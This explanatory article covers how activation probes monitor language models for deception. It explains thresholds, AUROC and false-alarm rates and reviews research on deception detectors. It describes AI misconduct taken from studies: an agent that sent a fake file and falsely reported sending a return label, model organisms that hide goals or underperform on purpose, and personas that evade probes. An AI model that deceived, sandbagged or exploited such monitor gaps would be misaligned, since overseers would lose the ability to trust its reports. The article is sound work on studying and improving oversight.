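# Monitoring an AI system's internal states with noisy probes

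## Probes, hidden states and alarms: the background

A probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations and scores them for one property, such as whether a language model is deceiving its user or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. AI developers use probes to monitor language models in operation and to audit them before release. Because nobody can observe the property directly, an operator relies on a score that tends to be higher when the property is present, and on a rule for deciding when the score is high enough to act on. As with smoke detectors and blood tests, the reading is imperfect evidence, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch the real cases.

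### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation, and passes it on to the next layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader because they are raw numbers. A probe condenses an activation into a single number, losing most of that information.

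The simplest kind is the linear probe. If x is the activation, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant, then

score = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each entry of x by the matching entry of w and add up the products. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy network whose activations have three entries, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5, 2) scores 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.92. The activation (0.5, 1, 0) scores −1, which becomes 0.27.

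Training a probe means finding good values for w and b. Engineers collect texts, label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not, run them all through the language model and save the activations from one layer. Starting from arbitrary weights, they compute the logistic output p for every text and measure the error by the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text labelled 0. Confident mistakes produce large errors. For a text labelled 1, an output of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6, while an output of 0.9 gives only 0.1. Gradient descent then changes the probe's weights, but not the language model, in small steps that lower the total error. For a single text, the step in w is proportional to (label − p) times the activation x, so a text labelled 1 with too low an output moves w towards its activation, and a text labelled 0 with too high an output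 moves w away from its activation.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes in much this way at Google DeepMind for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using activations from a middle layer and 1,000 passes over the training set. Because a prompt has many tokens but needs one verdict, their simplest probe averages w·x over all the tokens. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) replaces the cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once it is far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary. It treats any score above zero as a sign of harmfulness or dishonesty.

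The logistic output depends on the mix of examples in the training set, so it may not match the probability of deception in use. If half of the training texts were deceptive but only one in ten thousand texts is deceptive in use, an output of 0.92 greatly overstates the chance of deception. This matters less for an alarm, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores raises the same alarms, provided the operator rescales the cut-off in the same way.

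### From a score to an alarm

The cut-off is a threshold. In the Gemini work, a score above the threshold allows the system to run a misuse mitigation instead of simply continuing to generate. Depending on the system, an alarm might block the answer, pass the case to a slower and more expensive classifier, or call in a human reviewer. The whole chain is short:

hidden state → activations → score → alarm

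Machine-learning papers often use "hidden state" to mean the activations themselves. In statistics, it means the unobserved condition that produces the observations, such as deceptive or honest, and this is the meaning relevant to monitoring. The condition need not be a switch somewhere inside the network. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, distinguishes four possible targets for a monitor: a property of the input, the model's future behaviour, a property of the finished output, and a causal state. A probe that recognises dangerous prompts has the first kind of target, so its success is not evidence that it can detect the model's intentions. Under Gao's rule, researchers may not rename the target after the experiment to make a stronger claim.

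A monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on the unit used to count it. A step is one reading of the probe, at either a token or one turn of an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions). An episode is a whole response, conversation or task. The alarm unit is whatever the operator loses to a false alarm. If one alarm halts a user's task, the unit is the task, however many steps it contained. Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of benign steps will wrongly flag 40% of benign tasks with ten steps, and 64% of those with twenty, if the errors are independent.

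Lowering any misuse classifier's threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users, whether or not the classifier reads activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger hacking abilities, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign requests.

### Where the noise comes from

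A probe's readings don't fluctuate randomly the way a thermometer's do, because the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into activations, is deterministic. The same text in the same model gives the same activations, apart from rounding in the hardware. Chance plays a part when the model picks its next token, but once the token is in the text, its activation is determined. Gao therefore writes the activation as a fixed function of everything the model has been given to process.

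"Noise" here means variation across inputs that the probe cannot attribute to the hidden state. An honest answer about tax law and an honest answer about a murder mystery get different scores, though the hidden state is the same. The spread of scores over thousands of honest answers is called the benign distribution. Running the same text through the model ten times does not measure this spread, because it gives the same score each time. The noise also depends on the population of texts as much as on the probe. When the texts in use differ from those on which engineers trained the probe or set its threshold (distribution shift), the error rates can change even if the probe stays the same.

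Some of the variation comes from the labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives every token in a completion the label of the whole completion, which is convenient because people can judge answers more easily than tokens. But if the falsehood takes up only 12 tokens of a 200-token dishonest answer, the other 188 are labelled "dishonest" even though they are ordinary text. The label may also capture the wrong property. An engineer who obtains lies by instructing a model to lie has labelled obedience to an instruction, and a model that deceives unprompted might have different internal states.

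Overlapping representations add more noise to a probe's score. Interpretability researchers generally hold that a network represents far more concepts than its activations have entries, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions f₁, f₂ and so on, with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on. The score is then c₁(w·f₁) + c₂(w·f₂) + … + b, where w is the probe's weight vector and b is its bias. Even if w points exactly along f₁, the concept of interest, another concept with an overlap of only 0.2 contributes as much to the score when it is five times as strong.

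A probe can also react to context that resembles evidence of the hidden state but is unrelated to it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, on an independent set of prompts, linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A question about how to kill a stuck computer process could trigger such a probe. Long prompts can cause the opposite error, making a probe miss what it should flag. If ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 points higher than the rest, the average over the prompt rises by only 0.05. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and one of their remedies is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

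A linear probe can draw only one flat boundary through the space of activations. Suppose a network represents what it believes to be true along one direction and what it asserts along another. A lie is a mismatch between the two, where the network asserts something it believes is false or denies something it believes is true. No weighted sum of the two quantities separates mismatches from matches, so a linear probe can detect the lie only if the network also represents the mismatch as a direction of its own. Non-linear probes can draw a curved boundary because they first transform the activation, for instance by multiplying it by a matrix and setting negative entries in the result to zero. However, their fit is less stable. Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained from different random starting points vary widely in quality, especially non-linear probes.

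### Measuring how well a score separates two states

The false-positive rate is the share of benign units that raise an alarm. If 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations raise one, the rate is 2%. The detection rate is the share of bad units that raise an alarm. If 30 of 50 harmful conversations raise one, the rate is 60%. Both rates depend on the threshold. A calibrated threshold is one that an operator has set, using benign data held back from training, to keep the false-positive rate within a stated limit.

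AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is popular because it is a single number that can be calculated without deciding how to weigh missed bad cases against false alarms. But it can mislead because, without that decision, it averages over thresholds that no operator would use.

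The remaining measures compare two probability distributions. For example, an observer might see a series of coin tosses without knowing whether the coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under the bad state than under the benign one. With the loaded coin as the bad state, heads has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and tails has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One head is weak evidence for the loaded coin, and one tail is stronger evidence against it. For independent observations the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

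The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log likelihood ratio per observation when the bad state holds. For the coin it is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The divergence is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, so ten tosses of the loaded coin yield 3.7 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1.

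The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. An alarm going off is also an event, so an alarm rule's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the monitor's observations in the two states.

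### A running example

Suppose that each step's score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that the mean is 0 in the benign state and 1 in the bad state, and that scores are independent from step to step. Then half of all bad steps score below 1, and 16% of benign steps score above 1.

The AUROC is the probability that a random bad step scores higher than a random benign one. The bad score minus the benign score is normal with mean 1 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. But if the operator accepts false alarms on only 1% of benign steps, the threshold must be 2.33, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1%. A bad step exceeds that threshold only when its score is more than 1.33 standard deviations above its own mean, which happens about 9% of the time.

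| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 38.9% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 26.0% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(x − 1/2). It is 0.61 at a score of 0, 1 at the midpoint of 0.5, and 6.2 at the 1% threshold, so even a step that barely raises the alarm counts as moderate evidence. The KL divergence is half a nat per step. The total variation distance is 0.38, which is the gap between the two rates in the table's first row and the largest gap that any rule for judging a single step can achieve. An operator who wants to do better therefore needs a better probe or more steps. Ten bad steps carry 5 nats in total on average, and sequential tests exploit this accumulation.

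A better probe helps less than its AUROC might suggest. If the bad state moved the mean by 2 instead of 1, the AUROC would rise to 0.92, but the probe would still miss 63% of bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate. Probes can do worse on real scores than a normal curve would imply. Gao reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts at a task. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% over sets of ten attempts, it caught none of 38 bad cases.

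The example makes other assumptions that favour the monitor. It supposes the operator knows both distributions exactly, but examples of real deception by a deployed model are scarce. It also supposes the probe's readings at different tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so a phrase that causes an error at one token will probably cause an error at the next.

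States that come and go can be modeled with a hidden Markov chain, a system that moves at random between unseen states, each of which produces visible observations. The chance of the next move depends only on the present state. For example, a lathe's cutting tool may be either sharp or worn. The inspector cannot see the tool and can only measure the diameters of the finished parts, which always vary a little and vary more once the tool is worn. Similarly, an agent might have a 1% chance at each step of moving from the benign state to the bad one and a 10% chance of moving back, while the monitor sees only scores drawn from the two normal curves. Whether deception in a language model comes and goes like this is an empirical question, and the chain is a convenient assumption until someone has tested it.

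### Present use

Probes are attractive mainly because they require little computation. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model of comparable ability read every conversation could double the cost. Their probes are designed to detect cyber-offensive requests in users' prompts, and the work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

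Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, document a different use: auditing a model's internals, which the cards call white-box analysis. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that card, an automated pipeline picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), flagged transcripts in which those features reached the 99th percentile, and then clustered and filtered the results. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions in activation space without labels, but each feature works like a probe, producing a score that is compared with a threshold, in this case the percentile. A percentile threshold determines how much material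 the auditors have to review, but it doesn't measure what share of the material is bad.

The latest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November 2026 and again has a white-box section, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers in a walk-through of the card. The method is now more elaborate. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for a given internal state. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the prevalence is still unclear, which the vocabulary of alarms helps to explain. The 43%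 is the share of transcripts that reached the cut-off. Estimating the share in which the model really took the situation for a test would also require the false-positive and detection rates of the investigator and judge as a combined system.

### The older fields behind the theory

Statistical methods for noisy alarms are much older than language models. In the 1920s, factory engineers began to plot product measurements on control charts, and somebody had to inspect the machine when a measurement fell outside set limits. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a scheme that accumulates small deviations instead of waiting for a large one. Quality control also provides two measures that a false-positive rate leaves out. The average run length is the mean number of benign steps between false alarms, and the detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the bad state to the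 alarm. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 gives an average run length of 100 steps and an average delay of about 11 steps.

Sequential analysis is the study of tests in which the tester decides after each observation whether to stop or collect more data. It grew out of the inspection of military supplies in the Second World War. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, uses monitors to check a running program against a formal specification. Researchers in the field also study which specifications a monitor can check, given what it can observe.

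Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for applying these statistical methods to deployed language models. Each interaction yields a score, and a detection statistic combines all the scores so far. The alarm time is when the statistic first exceeds a limit b, chosen to control false alarms while the system behaves normally. The procedure doesn't require a probe. Xie would build it on the visible record of prompts, responses and feedback, with internal representations as an optional refinement, because they are specific to one model and often unavailable to whoever does the monitoring. This objection is fair for an outside auditor but weaker for a developer such as Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which already has the activations and can read them before the response is complete.

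## How accurate today's probes are, and why their error rates are uncertain

Published detection rates for deception probes range from almost zero to 99%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the probes, but much of it comes from how the researchers produced the deception, labelled it and set the detection threshold.

### Near-perfect scores in 2025

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported some of the best early results in 2025. It trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open-weight model. In one training set, each example was a simple factual statement preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Apollo then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated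 chat replies raised an alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Apollo still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

The probe fired far less on ordinary chat than on the honest answers in the test scenarios, so it may partly detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself. It also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. We therefore can't use a 1% false-positive rate on recipes and homework help to estimate the rate on honest conversations about fraud.

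The detection rate also depends on a detail of the code. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They found that the released program set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the benign replies. The published method averages the token scores within each reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of benign replies exceed it. After the correction, detection on a role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%, with the same method and the same kind of data. Pooling gives long replies more weight than short ones, so a few short replies with high averages could have had little effect on the original threshold, which may explain why it was too low.

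### What AUROC leaves out

That correction would not have changed the AUROC, which can be high even when detection at strict thresholds is very poor. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. False-positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that detects nothing at those rates can therefore still have an AUROC of 0.99.

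Two invented probes, both with an AUROC of 0.90, show how this happens. Probe A's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 on benign inputs and 1.81 on bad ones. Probe B's scores follow the same distribution on 98% of benign inputs, but the other 2% are texts that strongly resemble deception, such as chapters of a spy novel, and score around 6. Its mean score on bad inputs is 1.97, just high enough to keep its AUROC at 0.90.

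| False-positive rate | Probe A detects | Probe B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 72% |
| 5% | 57% | 54% |
| 2% | 40% | 5% |
| 1% | 30% | under 0.01% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the probes look equally good. To get down to 1%, the operator of probe B has to raise the threshold to the middle of the benign outliers' scores. Almost every bad case scores below that threshold, so the probe misses it. A test set with 100 benign texts would contain about two of these outliers, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

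Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, and put them under pressure through corrupted files, usage limits or messages from apparent authorities. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled a report as falsification if the record contradicted an explicit claim.

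To run the probes, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored each transcript by its highest token score. On transcripts from Google's Gemini, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all the falsified transcripts when 5% of neutral turns were allowed to raise false alarms, 56.8% at 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. A combined detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 74.4%, 35.9% and 17.9% at the same false-alarm rates.

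The 18.9% and 56.8% rates represent seven and 21 of only 37 falsified transcripts. Their 95% confidence intervals, which account only for sampling error, are roughly 10% to 34% and 41% to 71%. The second rate is clearly higher, but the 18.9% estimate is too imprecise to use in a specification.

The units also differ, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn and detections per transcript. Their transcripts averaged 16 turns, so with independent errors a 1% rate per turn would become 15% per transcript. The actual rate must be lower, because the AUROC, which compares whole transcripts, leaves an area of only 0.021 above the curve. At the strict threshold, the probe misses 81% of the bad transcripts. If f is the share of honest transcripts that raise an alarm at that threshold, then 0.81 × f cannot exceed 0.021, so f is at most 2.6%. Either the false alarms cluster in a few transcripts,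 or the neutral turns used to set the threshold were unlike those in the test.

The activations in this experiment came from GLM as it read text written by Gemini. The result is evidence that a false report leaves a trace in the activations of a model reading it, but it does not show whether the trace was stronger in the model that wrote the report.

### Lies that come from training

Apollo trained its probes on a model that was following instructions to lie. The more worrying case is a model that acquires a hidden aim during training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of lie.

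For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 system prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. They collected about 5,000 samples on each of 31 open models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. One behaves as though the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another gets maths questions wrong on purpose when they are in English. The organisms mention the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, but deny it in the answer.

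The detectors were:

- a language model that read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought
- a probe built to Apollo's recipe
- a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no when someone asks whether it has just lied
- a classifier that uses no activations, only the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.

The researchers trained the last three separately for every model and every organism. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases that raise no alarm. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

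| Median result | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

For the Apollo-style probe, the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1) shrank from 70 percentage points to 4. Its AUROC fell less, which means that the scores still ranked many lies above honest answers but the threshold, set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. The transcript reader still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had included only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

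The Apollo-style probe also performed at chance when the researchers put the gender instructions in an ordinary model's prompt, so it fails on this type of lie with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in performance.

Different kinds of lies may need different probes. For every test dataset, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found at least one probe trained for a particular type of deception that beat the general-purpose baseline. But this only helps an operator who knows which type to expect. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on that paper's more varied data and tested them on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains for some models and losses for others. An error rate measured on one dataset is hard to apply to another,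 even for a single model.

### Larger models and larger training sets

Detection seems to improve with scale. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found a similar pattern in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of up to 163,016 transcripts labelled for falsehoods, and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a secret side task alongside their assigned work. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. On the largest models, most had AUROCs above 0.90. Accuracy was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

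The results were also less stable on small models. These probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. Rewording the question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models in the same family with 9 billion or more.

In November 2026, FAR.AI followed this with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It is used to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform on unfamiliar material as models grow. The second use is more valuable to an operator, because the transcripts an operator monitors will rarely resemble those a probe was trained on.

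FAR.AI also tried its probes on seven of the UK institute's model organisms and one of its own, with much better results than in June. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on the maths underperformer. So the earlier decline was not a fixed limit of probes. But the new tests were not a clean replication, because the training data, probe designs and selection of honest answers all differed.

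FAR.AI's own model organism steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the organism behaved like the original model, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right in both cases, and an audit run with that persona active would miss the hidden goal.

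They explain the maths underperformer in a similar way. The model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it without context. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They also found supporting evidence with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. The explanation may well be correct, but if any disagreement between probe and label can be explained by a wrong label, the test no longer measures the probe's error rate.

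### Why confident labels are missing

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this problem affects the whole field. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest, and they think the necessary examples don't yet exist.

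Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any beliefs about what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To check, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, and few datasets include such experiments.

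Role-play raises a different doubt. Chat models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often use fictional scenarios to encourage deception. The model may then be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. Or the prompt may change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers would be sincere.

Smith and colleagues weigh five ways around these problems and consider them valuable but insufficient.

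One approach is to label falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. FAR.AI does this with transcripts that already contain the truth, for example in a tool's output. It estimates its labelling error rate at 0.74%, using another language model as the reference. That model applied nearly the same definition, so the figure measures mistakes in applying the definition, not whether the probed model believed the statements were false. The approach also misses cases where a model misleads with true statements.

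Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones, whose written reasoning may reveal less. Fine-tuned model organisms give researchers more control, but they must still establish what the organism believes and why it acts as it does. Examples from real use would be more natural, but they also have drawbacks. Finally, researchers can train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. This approach has often worked in machine learning, but to check whether it has worked here, researchers need the complex examples that they lack.

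How much the missing labels matter depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues separate a weak hope, that detectors will help to find bad behaviour alongside other tools, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". A false report from an agent harms the person who delegated the task whether or not it was strategic, and a record of what the agent did is enough to label the report as false. The argument about missing labels has much less force in that case. It seems to me decisive against the strong hope for now, since no number of behavioural labels can establish what a model believes.

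### What wrong labels do to the measured rates

Suppose a share e of the cases labelled bad are really benign. If d is the true detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

measured detection rate = (1 − e) × d + e × f

Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies labelled deceptive are actually honest. A probe that flags 90% of deceptive replies (d) and 1% of honest ones (f) would flag 720 of the 800 deceptive replies and 2 of the 200 honest ones, so its measured detection rate would be 72.2%. A worse probe, one that flags only 72.2% of deceptive replies, would get the same result if every label were correct, so the measured rate alone doesn't show whether the probe or the labels are at fault.

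Label errors of this size do occur. Cooney and colleagues used a separate model to check the labels in a published dataset where models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions incorrectly, supposedly to avoid helping with harm. The check flagged 34% of the "lie" labels as wrong, often apparently because the official answer was doubtful. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a measured detection rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 90%.

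The check also disputed 13% of the labels on answers marked honest, and errors in these labels distort the measured rates more at strict thresholds. If a share h of the "benign" cases are really bad, the measured false-positive rate is (1 − h) × f + h × d, where f is the true false-positive rate and d is the detection rate. With h = 13%, the probe above would appear to raise false alarms on 12.6% of honest answers instead of 1%. Even h = 0.74% would make a true false-positive rate of 0.1% look like nearly 0.8%. An operator who raised the threshold in response would lose real detections, because most of the apparent false alarms were correct.

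Both formulas assume that the probe scores a mislabelled case like any other case of its true kind. Role-play probably breaks this assumption. Suppose half of the examples labelled deceptive are role-play, and the probe flags 98% of those but only 50% of the real deception. The measured detection rate is then 74%, although the rate for real deception is 50%. Wrong labels can therefore raise a probe's measured accuracy as well as lower it, so a high test score doesn't show that the labels were correct.

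### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Better evidence about what models believe reduces this uncertainty. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, the original Llama model confessed to each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

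The researchers required their own organisms to show some sign of the trained belief in their chain of thought, then tested whether the belief carried over to new situations. For example, they asked the gender organisms to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths underperformers reasoned about holding back.

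The formula can be used to check whether bad labels could explain the poor results on trained lies. If a fraction e of the lies are mislabelled, the gap between the detection and false-positive rates is multiplied by 1 − e. If the Apollo-style probe were as good on trained lies as on prompted ones, its gap would fall from 70 points to 4 only if 94% of the trained lies were mislabelled. For the Did-You-Lie probe, 52% would have to be mislabelled. These are rough calculations from medians, but errors on that scale are hard to believe because every retained lie comes with a chain of thought that mentions the hidden belief. Most of the decline must therefore come from the detectors and their thresholds.

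Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verification limits the test. Establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can expose. It excludes lies that leave no trace in the chain of thought, which are arguably the ones for which a probe would be most useful. The chain of thought is also imperfect evidence, because the researchers trained the model organisms on written reasoning about the hidden behaviour, and a model could learn to reproduce such text without holding the belief.

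The organisms may also be easier to catch than a model that learned to deceive in some other way. The researchers instructed a model to behave in a certain way, recorded the results and trained the model to do the same without the instruction, so the organisms' lies probably still resemble prompted ones. All 13 come from two closely related Qwen models, and none was trained to evade a probe.

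## Setting an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Few examples can be confidently labeled as deception, but an operator can usually collect thousands of ordinary conversations that are almost certainly benign. The standard methods for setting an alarm threshold need only these benign conversations. They limit the false-positive rate, but the detection rate depends on the probe.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

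A monitor's scores are calibrated as probabilities if 90% of the cases that score 0.9 are actually bad, 20% of those that score 0.2 are actually bad, and so on. Its alarm threshold is calibrated if the false-positive rate stays within a stated limit. A monitor can have either property without the other.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed around 0 and bad scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If benign and bad cases are equally common, a cut-off of 1 minimises total errors, and 16% of benign cases exceed it. If bad cases are twice as common as benign ones, the best cut-off by the same measure drops to 0.65 and the false-positive rate rises to 25.7%, as *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) calculates. In both situations, a case scoring exactly at the cut-off has a 50% probability of being bad. A cut-off of 1.65 keeps the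 false-positive rate at 5% however common bad cases are, because that rate depends only on the benign scores.

A probe that greatly overstates the chance of deception can still have a guaranteed false-positive rate, because the alarms depend only on the order of the scores. The operator can't work out from that rate alone what share of the alarms will be real, because that share also depends on how common deception is.

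### The best rule for a fixed budget

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) introduced the idea of fixing one error rate and then minimising the other. Neyman and Pearson doubted that a test based on probability could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, for example by rejecting true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times. Similarly, an alarm set at a 1% false-positive rate follows from a policy with a known error rate, but it doesn't establish that the flagged conversation is deceptive. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator, and compared it to deciding how many judges' votes a court should need for a conviction.

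Their lemma identifies the best rule once someone has chosen the budget. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a score x in the benign state and f₁(x) its density in the bad state. The rule is to raise an alarm when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > k

with k set so that the false-positive rate equals the budget α. No other rule with a false-positive rate of α or less has a higher detection rate. (If many cases have exactly the same ratio, the rule may have to flag some of them at random to use up the budget.)

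The reason is that flagging a score adds its probability in the benign state to the false-alarm rate and its probability in the bad state to the detection rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore the detection gained per unit of false-alarm rate. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate α must flag some scores with a ratio below k in place of some with a ratio above k, which loses more detection than it gains.

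In the running example, the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the ratio. The 9.2% detection rate is therefore the highest that any rule using one score can achieve at a 1% false-positive rate.

The two kinds of threshold give different results for the invented probe B, whose highest scores, around 6, came from benign texts such as spy novels. A score of 6 is therefore strong evidence that an input is benign. At a 1% false-positive rate, a likelihood-ratio rule would raise an alarm only for scores between about 2.35 and 4.3. It would catch 34% of bad inputs, while an ordinary threshold would catch almost none. But an operator should hesitate before ignoring the highest scores, because an unfamiliar kind of deception might produce them too.

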